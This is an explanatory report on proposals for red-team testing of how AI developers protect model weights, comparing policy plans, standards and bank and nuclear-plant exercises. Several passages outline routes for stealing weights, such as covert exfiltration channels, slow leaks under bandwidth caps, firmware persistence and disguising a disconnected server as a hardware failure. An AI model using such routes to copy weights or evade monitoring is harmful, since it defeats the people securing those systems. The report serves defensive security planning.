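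Gladstone replied in a comment on Mowshowitz's essay that the numbers only illustrated how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and that the plan said so in several places. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway, so he thought Gladstone should have used figures it would really choose.

The choice of computing threshold determines how many models must be tested with state-grade attacks. The example figures put GPT-3.5 in Tier 3, but Mowshowitz did not think a leak of its weights would be a big deal. Using scarce government hackers to test such a model would waste their time. A threshold set too high would miss models that need this testing. Commenters on his essay argued that any fixed figure becomes less useful as researchers learn to train capable models with less computing. Companies would also have a reason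 to stay just below it. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by choosing which models to test based on their capabilities, but it would first need reliable tests of dangerous abilities.

Other critics feared that regulation would damage American competitiveness. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the plan accepted that rules would impose some costs on the few companies they covered. It argued that security was different, since a rival that can steal American models gains from every American advance. This reply is stronger for security tests than for limits on training, because a developer that passes a hard test keeps its model and its lead. However, the developer would lose some time and money, while a foreign competitor without such rules would not.

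Mowshowitz thought the plan had missed the best arguments against regulation. Governments often write rules badly, he expected interested parties to distort them, and large companies might learn to use them to their advantage. Under a testing rule, officials might ask for proof that a test took place, which is easy to check, instead of asking how far the attackers got. The biggest developers could afford to hire the few firms with the right skills and would have the most influence over what counted as a proper attack. Mowshowitz still favoured rules of this general kind because he considered the alternative worse.

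In a later guide for Congress, Gladstone AI again urged lawmakers to strengthen licensing, liability, and whistleblower protections.

### Special forces and the NSA: the 2025 report

In April 2025, two of the three authors published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a heavily redacted report that explicitly mentions staged attacks. The report examines how the government might work with companies to build AI systems far more capable than people. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists over twelve months, including former government hackers and members of elite special forces units.

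The report cites a former OpenAI researcher who said red teamers had found a weakness that, in his judgement, would have let any employee copy model weights from the company's servers undetected. The company had logged the weakness in internal documents but had not fixed it. He also knew of a separate flaw that could give users access to the weights. He said that staff had reported both problems to managers, that they remained open for months, and that he did not know whether anyone had fixed them since.

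This account comes from one anonymous person and is partly blacked out. If it is accurate, the testers did their job and the problem was what happened afterwards. A licence with a repair deadline would address that problem, but Harris and Harris did not repeat the 2024 proposal for a licensing agency in their advice on testing. They wanted the National Security Agency (NSA) to work directly with all the leading AI companies on their software and network security, "alongside private sector red teams", and to include "very robust pentesting activities" in that work. The wording does not make clear whether the NSA would run the tests itself or help the companies deal with what private testers found.

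Their most detailed recommendation concerned new data centres. In November 2024 the authors and former special forces operators had visited a site that housed AI computers. One operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. The authors valued the facility at $2 billion. That attack's estimated cost is well within RAND's OC3 budget, although the estimate relied on skills from a government's special forces.

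Harris and Harris recommended that current and former special operators take part in red teaming, penetration testing and tabletop exercises (talking through an attack) from the design stage. The builders would coordinate this work with the US government. During construction, the testers would look for weaknesses introduced by new equipment as it arrived. Harris and Harris also proposed attacking small prototypes, such as a group of eight AI chips on a simulated network, and correcting the faults before building anything larger.

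Testing early saves money because some faults are in the building itself. Side-channel attacks can exploit electromagnetic signals, sounds or vibrations as well as power use, and the defences include shielding and greater distance between the servers and the walls. Gladstone AI thought that nobody could add these properly to an existing data centre. Its researchers had watched a live demonstration in which an attacker worked out the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption. A security expert told them that even reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings.

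A design that passes at this stage can still fail later as staff change, suppliers send different parts, and employees make copies of the weights that the designers never expected. The published text sets no interval for repeating the tests once a site is running and gives no pass mark.

Some of these attacks would aim to destroy equipment, while RAND's levels deal with theft. Harris and Harris argued that during a race between countries, sabotage can make theft easier. If an enemy wrecks the most secure data centre, its owner may move the work to a less secure one, where the weights are easier to steal. They acknowledged that outside such a race, a company under no pressure to continue could keep the weights safe and wait.

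Gladstone AI also questioned the line between SL3 and the levels above it. Intelligence officials had told the company that criminal groups often receive training or support from states and use advanced methods as a result. Testers who imitate an ordinary criminal gang might therefore miss methods that a state-backed one would use.

Under the 2024 plan, companies protected their models according to rules that officials wrote and enforced. In 2025, Harris and Harris proposed a more direct role for government. They wanted intelligence agencies to help design the buildings and even the chips, regularly share warnings with companies, and bring in people who had carried out attacks for governments. This overlaps with Nevo's case for state testers, although Harris and Harris gave private teams a larger part. They also wanted American agencies to conduct offensive operations against foreign spies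 and rival AI projects, arguing that no defence can be perfect.

They also gave up on perfect protection against attacks on infrastructure, and wanted security good enough for the United States to identify the attacker and threaten retaliation. An exercise with that aim would score defenders on whether they could tell who had attacked, and losing a machine would not automatically count as failure. This standard would work badly for weights, because retaliation cannot bring back a copied file.

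The report still allowed for legal conditions. It noted that data centres follow security requirements mainly because customers write them into contracts, and it called for executive or legislative action to make the requirements stricter and more consistent. It also suggested exempting AI data centres from environmental review if they met security requirements, much as IFP's *Special Compute Zones* pairs faster permits with better security.

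### Rules and promises by late 2026

By 2026 the United States still had no agency like the one Gladstone had proposed. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) criticised the lack of a federal body responsible for studying new risks to data centres, coordinating with industry and leading the response to an attack. The think tank wanted Congress to create a single federal framework.

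The European Union has gone furthest with binding law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing for dangerous model behaviour. Developers must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act does not require them to test that security with a staged attack.

The EU's code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any others it expects. The code lists red teaming as one way to check the defences. A signatory that expects attacks from a foreign intelligence service should therefore plan for them, but each company decides for itself whether to expect such attacks, and the code does not require its defences to withstand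 a simulated one.

Developers also write much of the detail. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template called *Safety and Security Framework* (2025). It draws mainly on the code's safety and security chapter and leaves placeholders for a company to complete, so two companies could follow it and prepare for quite different attackers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also relies on documents that companies write. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering, and the state can fine a company that breaks its published commitments. A developer that promises annual red-team attacks must therefore carry them out, but the law does not require that promise or specify what kind of attacker the tests should simulate.

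The White House accord of September 2026 is legally weaker than Gladstone AI's plan because it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, though its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could hire skilled attackers to test the controls, but none of the reported commitments requires companies to allow it.

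## Testing in the compute-zone plan and in proposals from CNAS and others

A government can offer companies benefits for agreeing to staged attacks instead of forcing them to accept the attacks. Early in 2025, the Institute for Progress proposed a bargain that could work this way. The federal government would set up "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build computer clusters for training AI models. Each cluster would draw at least 5 gigawatts, as much as several nuclear power plants produce and about 50 times what the largest AI clusters used at the time. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power stations. In return, it would require AI and computing companies to invest in enough security to defend against the most sophisticated attackers.

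### Electricity in exchange for security

IFP described the weak security of AI companies as a market failure, for the same reasons Nevo later gave: a company doesn't bear the full harm of a theft, and it falls behind if it spends heavily on security when its competitors don't. The bargain addresses the second problem, because every company that wanted the government's help would have to meet the same requirement.

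Some evidence suggests that competition discourages precautions. Withers (2025) pointed out in *Tipping the Scales*, a CNAS report on AI and hacking, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both admitted in their safety frameworks that they might skip precautions they would otherwise think justified if competitors with similar models went without them. These admissions cover risk precautions in general, so they do not show how much competition weakens the protection of weights.

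IFP's second explanation for weak security is that private companies generally lack the expertise to stop the best attackers and need help from the intelligence agencies. The bargain addresses the cost of security, and government help addresses the lack of expertise. IFP classed its testing proposal as government help, which affects whether a company could refuse it.

The bargain depends on how much companies want quick access to power. Electricity is a small part of their costs. IFP put the cost of building a data centre at about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life, compared with roughly $550 a year for the chip's electricity. Getting connected is the hard part, since a new transmission line takes ten years on average.

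By a rough calculation, a delay that left the chips in a 5-gigawatt cluster idle for a month would waste more than $5 billion of their working life, five times the most that RAND allows for an entire OC5 operation. This assumes that each chip draws 700 watts and that cooling and other overheads add a quarter, so the cluster holds nearly 6 million chips. Companies would try not to buy the chips before the power was ready, so the real loss would be smaller. Even so, a company would gain far more from a faster permit than it would pay for a team of testers.

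### How the bargain could bind a company

The main legal tool in the plan is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry and finance production for national defence. Title I could move orders for gas turbines and transformers to the front of manufacturers' queues. Title III allows loans and purchase agreements, and IFP wanted to attach security requirements to them. A company would have to invest in protection against sophisticated attackers and "coordinate with the US government" on putting it in place.

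IFP cited several programmes that already attach security conditions to federal money. The government's 2009 grants for modernising the electricity grid required every recipient to carry out a cybersecurity plan. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories, the Commerce Department can demand regular reports on security and take money back from a company that breaks the rules.

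A testing condition would work better on a loan than on a permit. A loan runs for years, so the lender can require a new test each year and recall the money if a company refuses. Once a company has its permit and has built its power station, officials have much less to withhold. But the largest companies may not want the loans. IFP noted that they have healthy enough balance sheets to invest heavily in energy. They want the permits and the places in the equipment queue, which come before there is a working data centre for a red team to attack.

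Officials could deal with part of this problem by testing the design first. IFP suggested that the NSA help "red-team designs" for secure data centres, which would let officials delay a permit if the design had a weakness. The finished site may differ from the approved design, and the government would need a separate agreement to test it for as long as it exists.

The zones would also leave out many copies of the weights. IFP expected companies to put training clusters wherever they could find power, and to build the data centres that serve customers closer to those customers. Those data centres need the weights too, so a thief could attack one of them instead. Because IFP wanted commitments from the builders, operators and users of advanced data centres, officials could write terms that cover all of a company's sites, but the proposal does not state this explicitly.

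### Penetration testing as government help

IFP named seven standards and certification schemes that companies in the bargain should follow. They include the top level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors (CMMC Level 3), the "High" baseline that cloud providers must meet to hold sensitive unclassified federal data (FedRAMP), and a federal standard for hardware that protects sensitive data. IFP called them "a useful baseline" but considered them incomplete and poorly targeted for stopping the most sophisticated attackers. It asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify what they miss in AI hardware.

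This baseline already includes some testing. CMMC Level 3 requires a penetration test at least once a year, and FedRAMP requires one every year for cloud providers. A company that accepted these standards as conditions would therefore be tested regularly, but these are ordinary tests, and testers working to a checklist and an agreed scope may never try to reach the weights.

The more ambitious test appears in a separate list of ways for the government to "flexibly assist" companies. IFP proposed "a red team to conduct penetration testing of advanced AI data centers". The Defense Department, the NSA, the CIA, the FBI, Cyber Command, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could help. They would test "regularly and rigorously", using "the most sophisticated known attacks".

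The compute-zone plan calls for a red team to do penetration testing but doesn't specify whether the team should try to steal the weights or only list weaknesses. It also doesn't define "regularly" or specify what happens after a successful attack. "Known" attacks could include methods that the agencies have seen foreign spies use, but might exclude zero-days that the agencies are keeping for themselves. Nevo's proposal for quarterly exercises, which IFP published later that year, explicitly includes zero-days. One practical advantage of the compute-zone plan over Nevo's is that the FBI and CISA already work with private companies inside the United States.

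On 15 March 2025, the Institute for Progress (2025) sent a shorter version to the government, which was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. The submission recommended that officials adapt existing standards "as requirements" for the most advanced AI infrastructure. It again listed penetration testing as a form of help, along with staff screening and design advice. It did not name a testing agency or set a testing interval.

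In *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Fist was slightly firmer, writing that the programme "should include" a red team for AI infrastructure. Fist directs IFP's work on emerging technology and is also an adjunct fellow at CNAS. Under his plan, a White House "czar" would enlist eight agencies for the security work as a whole, but he did not say which of them would supply the red team.

If the test is treated as help, a company may show the testers more of its systems because a bad result will not lose it a permit, and the testers can then spend their time on the hardest parts of the defence. But if testing is voluntary, the company can also refuse it. The government could keep most of the benefit by making red-team access a condition of the bargain and penalising the company only if it refused a test or left a serious weakness open.

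Independent testing would be hard to arrange under IFP's plan. The NSA and other agencies would advise on a data centre's design, screen its staff and check its equipment for tampering, and some of the same agencies would then test it by attacking it. Officials who approved a supplier have little reason to want colleagues to break in through that supplier's equipment. The testers should at least report to someone who had no part in the design.

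### A government data centre for practising attacks

In its March submission, IFP also proposed that the Defense Department build and run a pilot AI cluster at SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. The project would not depend on any company's consent. IFP described the cluster as a testbed for new security measures, including access controls, monitoring and "red-teaming protocols".

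IFP proposed a special site because existing secure data centres and commercial AI data centres have different strengths. Government data centres for classified work control access strictly but do not need the speed or scale of AI training. Commercial AI data centres have that speed and scale but are built for performance. IFP wrote that no AI training data centre had yet reached SL4, though one probably could within a few years.

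The Defense Department would own the pilot, so its certified red teams could attack it under rules they already follow. Customers would not lose service if an attack went wrong. The teams could find out, for example, whether they can probe a running cluster's management network, which engineers use to control machines remotely, without spoiling a training run. IFP did not say how often the teams should attack or what the cluster must withstand to count as SL4. Under RAND's definition, an SL4 system should probably thwart an OC4 operation, so the pilot's testers would need resources close to that scale.

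The submission also proposed a prize for tamper-resistant enclosures for AI chips and servers. IFP did not describe how entries would be judged, but someone would presumably have to try to open the winning enclosure without triggering its defences. This would test only one part of a data centre.

### CNAS: security standards and tests of models

Two CNAS reports from 2025 make recommendations about AI and national security, but neither list of recommendations includes a staged attack on the systems that hold model weights. CNAS does not take institutional positions, so its reports represent only their authors' views.

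Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, came closest to the subject. She argued that the United States should keep the most advanced AI training at home or with its closest allies, while supplying less powerful computing to other countries on terms that protect American technology. She wanted the government to use bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization to agree on common security standards for AI data centres, covering physical security and the integrity of the chip supply chain. She did not propose red-team testing to check whether sites meet these standards.

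Much of Egan's report concerns the Gulf states. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates that included a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the same size as IFP's smallest cluster. The country would reportedly import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The security terms were not public, but Egan thought they would need to include strong physical and cyber protection for the AI technology stored there, checks on customers, and safeguards against diverting chips to China.

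Those yearly chip shipments would give Washington more leverage than a building permit, because it could withhold each year's chips until the site passed a test. Egan did not suggest this, but she wanted the United States to use its position as the only viable supplier to negotiate "proportionate security standards". The difficulty is that a foreign government would have to let American hackers attack a site on its territory.

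The host country could also be one of the attackers the site has to stop. Egan noted that the Emirates had kept close ties with China. G42, the Emirati company behind the AI build-out, had to give up its Chinese investments under a deal with Microsoft, but reportedly passed them to another fund controlled by the same sheikh as G42. A realistic test in Abu Dhabi would therefore include an insider backed by local officials. A realistic test would be easier to arrange in Australia, where Egan suggested a remote site protected to American security standards and modelled on Pine Gap, a secret base that the United States and Australia run together.

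The second report, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends testing models rather than the security around them. Officials would plan for mandatory tests of dangerous capabilities in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. The main agency would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models. The report also recommends regular tabletop exercises in which officials, companies and non-profit groups would rehearse their response to an AI incident. These exercises could show that a company doesn't know whom to call after a theft, but not whether a thief could get in.

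The tests that Withers discussed in *Tipping the Scales* also measure models' abilities, in this case hacking, but his examples are still useful for designing attacks on weights. METR had only six days to evaluate an OpenAI model in 2024 and was still finding ways to improve its performance when the time ran out. Google researchers raised models' scores on a test of finding software flaws by a factor of 20 by giving them better tools and letting them correct their own mistakes. Similarly, a short attack with weak tools could make a data centre's defences look stronger than they are. A report on a staged attack should therefore state how long the testers had and what they were allowed to use.

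In June, CNAS (2026) covered distillation, another way of taking a model's abilities, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a better one. A White House memorandum in April had found that foreign groups, mainly in China, were doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Distillation does not require the weights, so a red team that attacks servers would miss it. Testers would have to pose as customers and see how many answers they could collect before the company stopped them.

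In August, CNAS (2026) published a commentary urging the United States to go on the offensive against Chinese AI developers. It drew on five CAISI reports that evaluated Chinese models for security flaws and political bias. The weights of these models are public, so they need no protection from theft.

### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has written about protecting AI data centres and about staged attacks in separate proposals. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich wrote IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* after consulting 21 experts. Like IFP, they argued that companies underinvest in security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach. Their four recommendations were to set a security standard for AI data centres, fund research, share information about incidents and near misses, and move the supply of key components out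 of China.

None of the four is a staged attack, though a standard could include one. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich wanted NIST to lead the work in phases, starting with current best practice and ending with protection against the most capable states. Governments could then require the standard when they buy AI services or approve chip exports, and companies could use it to reassure insurers. NIST has since drafted guidance on AI data centres.

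Their account of the threats also suggests what testers should try. Thieves could move weights out through the main network, the separate network that engineers use to manage the machines, or a covert channel that nobody intended to carry data. A test limited to the main network would miss the other two routes. Side-channel attacks would be harder to test because AI chips' proprietary designs are hard for independent researchers to study. Testers would need the chip manufacturer's cooperation as well as the data centre owner's.

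IAPS's *After Mythos* is named after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to a limited group in 2026. The paper recommends that CISA and the NSA run a pilot in which AI systems carry out penetration testing and red teaming on a much larger scale than people could manage alone. The pilot would target federal networks, so it would not test how AI developers protect their weights. If it worked, the agencies could later bring the tools and experience to developers, but they would need the companies' consent or a legal power that they do not need on the government's own machines.

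In the table below, "none" means that the proposal does not call for a staged attack on weights or AI data centres.

| Proposal | Tester | Interval | Attacker to imitate | What compels the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, compute zones | A red team with help from six federal bodies | "Regularly" | Users of "the most sophisticated known attacks" | Nothing explicit. The red team is government help, though companies in the bargain must accept security requirements |
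| Institute for Progress, March 2025 submission | The government, with no agency named | Not stated | State-level attackers in general, and OC4 for the pilot if it follows RAND's definition of SL4 | Nothing for companies. The Defense Department would own the pilot |
| Fist | A red team, drawn from unspecified agencies | Not stated | Sophisticated state-level attackers in general | Nothing explicit, though federal help comes with security requirements |
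| Egan | None | None | None | Nothing. International standards and chip deals would set security terms |
| Egan and colleagues | None for weights. CAISI would evaluate models | None for weights | None | Nothing for weights. Tests of models could become mandatory |
| IAPS, data centre standard | None | None | None | Nothing yet. Procurement and export rules could enforce the standard |
| IAPS, *After Mythos* | CISA and the NSA, using AI systems | Repeated, with no fixed interval | Not stated | The government's authority over its own networks, which does not extend to AI developers |

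## How often to test and what must follow a successful attack

Nevo's proposal for IFP calls for exercises every quarter, while the compute-zone plan calls for testing "regularly" and RAND for "ongoing" testing. A company could satisfy the vaguer terms with very little effort, so a testing rule has to state what triggers a test. It also has to state what the company must do after a successful attack, because otherwise the company could file the report and leave the weights as easy to steal as before.

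### Calendars, standing teams and triggers

A calendar schedule requires tests at a fixed interval, such as every quarter or every year. Outsiders can easily check compliance, but the schedule does not adjust when the risk changes. A company that passes a test in January may open a data centre in February and run it untested until the next scheduled test. Defenders also know roughly when to expect the attack and may be unusually alert that month. A rule can make tests less predictable by fixing the number each year and letting the testers choose the dates.

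Under continuous testing, a standing team attacks the company all year. It can test a new system within days of installation and spend months on a slow attack that a visiting team would have to skip. A standing team costs more than a visiting one, and its members gradually learn things about the company that no outsider would know. If they are employees, they are also criticising their colleagues' work.

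A company can instead test whenever something important changes, such as when it opens a building, replaces a supplier, moves the weights to another cloud provider or finishes a more capable model. This focuses testing on where the risk has changed. The weakness of this approach is that it can be unclear what counts as a change. A new building is hard to hide, but a company that wants to avoid a test can call its new model an update.

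"Quarterly" sets a schedule, but "ongoing" could mean a standing team or a series of ordinary tests with no planned end. A company that hired a firm for two weeks every autumn might therefore claim to meet an "ongoing" requirement. A rule could prevent this by setting the maximum gap between tests or the minimum number of people who must be attacking at any time.

### Fitting years into a quarter

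An OC5 operation lasting three years takes 3,000 person-years, so a team would need 12,000 people to do the same work in three months. Many of the steps would take just as long with more people. An intelligence officer needs time to win an employee's trust, and a tampered part can't be delivered until the company orders one. The SolarWinds attackers kept their access for an estimated 14 months, or more than four quarters.

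Each quarter also has to include planning, a report and some repairs, so the attack itself might last only a few weeks. That makes testers easier to catch, because an intruder who does one small thing a week looks much less suspicious than one who has to hurry.

Quarterly tests could still cover all 38 attack routes on RAND's list in two years if each one tried five new routes. But real attackers combine routes, and simulating a slow attack would need a separate campaign lasting a year or more.

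If testers find a serious weakness early in a long campaign, they lose their way in if they report it, but leave it open to real thieves for months if they keep using it. One solution is for the testers to report the weakness at once and for the company to give them equivalent access, so that the campaign can continue after the repair.

### European financial firms

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required its most important financial firms to undergo long staged attacks, called "threat-led penetration testing," at least every three years. Regulators select the firms, which include large banks, insurers and clearing houses, and can ask a firm to test more or less often.

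This is adversary emulation, despite its name. An outside intelligence provider studies which groups are likely to attack the firm, and the testers copy those groups' methods on the firm's live systems. More detailed rules from 2025 require at least three attack scenarios and at least 12 weeks of active attack. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test beforehand. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login, so they can try the defences behind the obstacle.

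Those 12 weeks take up almost a full quarter, not counting preparation and reporting. Quarterly exercises at an AI developer would therefore have to overlap or be much shorter than the test European banks undergo once every three years.

The firms hire the testers, who need insurance and a record of similar work. The largest banks must use outside testers. Other firms can use their own staff if the regulator agrees, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. Firms' contracts must also oblige the technology companies running their critical systems to cooperate. An AI developer that rents its data centres would need the same clause.

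Afterwards, the attackers and defenders go through the attack together. Within eight weeks of the regulator accepting their reports, the firm must submit a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness, who will fix it and when. The regulator then certifies that the test followed the rules, so that other EU regulators can rely on it. The certificate does not mean the firm kept the attackers out, and the rules set no pass mark.

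### American nuclear plants

American nuclear plants must also face a staged attack at least every three years. Mock attackers with laser-equipped weapons try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core, so the result is fairly clear. The exercises last several days, and plant staff know the dates. Some guards fight the mock attackers while others protect the plant from real ones. An AI developer could similarly keep some analysts out of the exercise to watch for real intruders.

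The plants also practise between these evaluations. Rules adopted in 2009 require the guards who would respond to an attack to take part in a drill every quarter and a full mock attack every year. The plant runs the short quarterly drills, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission evaluates a larger exercise every three years.

In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association created a conflict of interest by choosing Wackenhut, which supplied the guards at many of the plants, to run the mock attack force. An AI security firm would have the same conflict if it tested a developer that buys its monitoring software.

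| | EU financial firms | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between tests | Three years, which the regulator can change | Three years for the evaluated exercise, with yearly exercises and quarterly drills in between |
| Attackers | Hired firms, or the company's own testers in some cases | A mock force that the commission evaluates |
| Attackers they imitate | Groups likely to target the firm | The official "design basis threat", which leaves out enemy states |
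| Length of the attack | At least 12 weeks | Several days |
| Who knows beforehand | A small control team | The plant |
| After a successful attack | A dated repair plan for the regulator | Temporary protection, then repairs that the commission checks |

### Repairing what the testers find

A nuclear plant that loses to the mock attackers must add temporary protection, such as extra guards, until it corrects the weakness. This duty would suit model weights, because a developer cannot get a stolen copy back. If testers find that any employee could copy the weights, the developer could take them off the affected servers that day, then look for a permanent fix. The former OpenAI researcher quoted by Harris and Harris described a weakness of this kind that stayed open for months after staff reported it.

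Taking a model offline as a temporary protection might cost a company millions of dollars a day, so its managers would have a reason to argue that the weakness was minor. Someone else should grade the findings. For the same reason, it would be risky to copy the Pentagon's practice of letting a system's owner accept a weakness and leave it unfixed.

Repair deadlines would have to vary with the weakness. A developer can revoke a login in minutes and replace faulty software in days or weeks, but correcting a building's shielding could take years. In that case, the realistic fix is to move the weights elsewhere by a fixed date.

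Some repairs also look complete when they are not. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warned about attacks on firmware, the low-level software built into a computer's parts, in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. Malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a new disk. Wiping a server after a test would not prove it was clean, so the testers should try the same route again.

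### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard sets out measures against the most capable states, but none of its controls requires a penetration test or a red team. The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 and wants AI companies to be able to reach that level of protection by 2028 or 2029. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the task force had about 100 people working on technical questions, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Industry security leaders steered the work. The standard's acknowledgements include a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA and Miyazono, who proposed the pilot against tampered models.

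The task force wrote its standard as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Each control is a short instruction, often with blanks for an organisation to fill in. An overlay copies selected controls, fills in some of the blanks and adds advice. For example, one control requires double-door entrances at locations the organisation chooses, but the SL5 overlay requires them at every entrance and exit of the "Red Zones", the hardened areas that hold the protected network.

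Version 0.1 covers 43 controls in ten of the catalogue's families. The task force chose measures that need years of preparation, such as secure buildings, staff vetting and security features in AI chips. Chip features must be designed in before manufacturing starts, so a company that asks for them later must wait for the next generation of chips.

The catalogue has a separate family for assessment, which includes penetration testing, penetration testing by an independent team, and red-team exercises, according to the online list *NIST 800-53 v5 Controls*. Version 0.1 uses nothing from that family. It contains the words "penetration testing" three times, each time in explanatory text copied from NIST that gives such testing as one possible method among several.

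A few of the controls do require some kind of check:

| Control | What it requires | When | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Tests of whether data can get out | The company chooses | Not specified |
| SA-11, developer testing | Testing of a system or part, and correction of the flaws found | The company chooses | Whoever develops the system or part |
| SR-5(2), assessment before acceptance | Checks that the security features of a sample of AI chips work | Before acceptance | The company or an outside body |
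| SR-6, supplier reviews | Assessment of all suppliers against the same criteria | Continuously | The company or an outside body |
| SR-10, inspection | Physical inspection of critical hardware for tampering | Before first use and periodically afterwards | Not specified |

The exfiltration test comes closest to a staged theft. It would mainly target a device that limits how much data can leave a "Weight Enclave", the isolated part of the network that stores the weights. The task force did not set an exact limit because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

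If the device limits output to 63 kilobytes a second, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take about a year. Copying a version compressed to a quarter of that size would take about three months. An OC5 attacker can spend years on an operation, so neither delay would stop the theft unless somebody noticed the leak in time.

Testers could measure the device's speed in an afternoon by sending out a file of random numbers, but finding out whether anyone would notice a slow leak could take months. Version 0.1 does not set an interval for either test, although it does require companies to rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest of its five sensitivity levels and every 13 months at the highest.

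The standard also lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager approve its secure buildings. In government practice, an outside authority accredits rooms for highly classified work. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-approval "provides meaningful security assurance". A staged break-in by outsiders would help answer that question.

Missing controls in version 0.1 do not excuse a company from testing. The overlay adds to existing requirements, and according to its introduction, SL5 will also need most of the controls in current high-security baselines. Open Security Architecture's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5 Control Catalogue* lists penetration testing in NIST's High baseline, the strictest of the three it shows. The task force plans to map its standard to such government baselines in later versions, which would probably bring in penetration testing. Red-team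 exercises are a separate entry in the catalogue, and the task force would have to decide whether to include them.

A company can hire a testing firm much faster than it can build a shielded data centre, so leaving tests until later is understandable. But a team able to imitate an OC5 operation could also take years to assemble, because its members need rare skills and perhaps security clearances. A company that started looking for testers only when it decided to switch on SL5 would probably finish the planned six-month switch before the testers completed a serious campaign.

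In *Security*, the text of a conference talk, Thiergart (2025), one of the task force's leaders, listed red teaming by the intelligence agencies among the ways policymakers could help companies reach SL4 or SL5. She also informally estimated that most leading AI companies were then finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, which suggests that many would have learned more from frequent, modest test attacks than from tests that imitated a top state.

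The group may now have a place to run harder tests. According to a researcher's profile on the website of MATS, an AI safety research programme, the group is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies. Testers could attack these sites without endangering real weights.

### NIST's draft on AI data centres

NIST's draft SP 800-239 also does not require penetration tests, red teams or independent assessors, and it sets no testing interval. Guo and Tomlinson published it for public comment in July 2026, with comments due by 25 September. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, describes the extra threats and offers basic recommendations.

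Guo and Tomlinson wrote that no established standards existed for the security of AI data centres, and that their draft was meant as groundwork for guidelines. They covered only the computing environment and left buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and staff to other work. They intend to use NIST's existing overlay for supercomputers when they write the guidelines, so the guidelines could still take a testing control from it.

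Guo and Tomlinson argued for continuous checks. They wrote that traditional audits rely on "point-in-time snapshots", while AI systems change all the time as developers update models and move data. They wanted automated records at every point where a system handles data. They also recommended "verification-by-design", which means building in tests, monitoring and compliance checks from the start of a data centre's development.

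Constant monitoring would reveal changes sooner, but only those its sensors pick up. A staged attack tests whether the sensors pick up an intruder. A good test could build on the draft's point that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so an attacker could disguise a disconnected server as another breakdown. Testers could disconnect a server in the same way and see whether the staff investigated.

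### How soon a result goes stale

When a company keeps out a red team, it shows that its defences held against the tools that team had, and AI is improving those tools quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) measured this improvement using narrow hacking tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. More than a third of the estimates came from experts' actual times. AISI then calculated the length of task that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

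In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate, measured from late 2024, was 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become between two staged attacks if either rate held.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
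|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 3 years | 23 times | About 200 times |

The bottom row is very uncertain because it extends a trend from little more than a year of data over three years. AISI described its curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. The newest models solved nearly all of these, so the tasks could no longer measure how much better those models were. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, which made the models look weaker than they were.

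Success on longer tasks does not translate directly into a greater chance of stealing weights. AISI's tasks covered only some of the skills a real attack needs. Its larger simulated company networks had no defenders and gave the models a foothold at the start. AISI did not claim to know how the models would perform against a real, defended company.

Even at the slower rate, the three-year interval used for banks and nuclear plants is a problem. If a hired team with the budget of a criminal gang fails to reach a developer's weights in January, a real gang could have a much better hacking model for the same money a year later. The earlier test would no longer show that the developer could withstand an OC3 attack, even if nothing at the company had changed.

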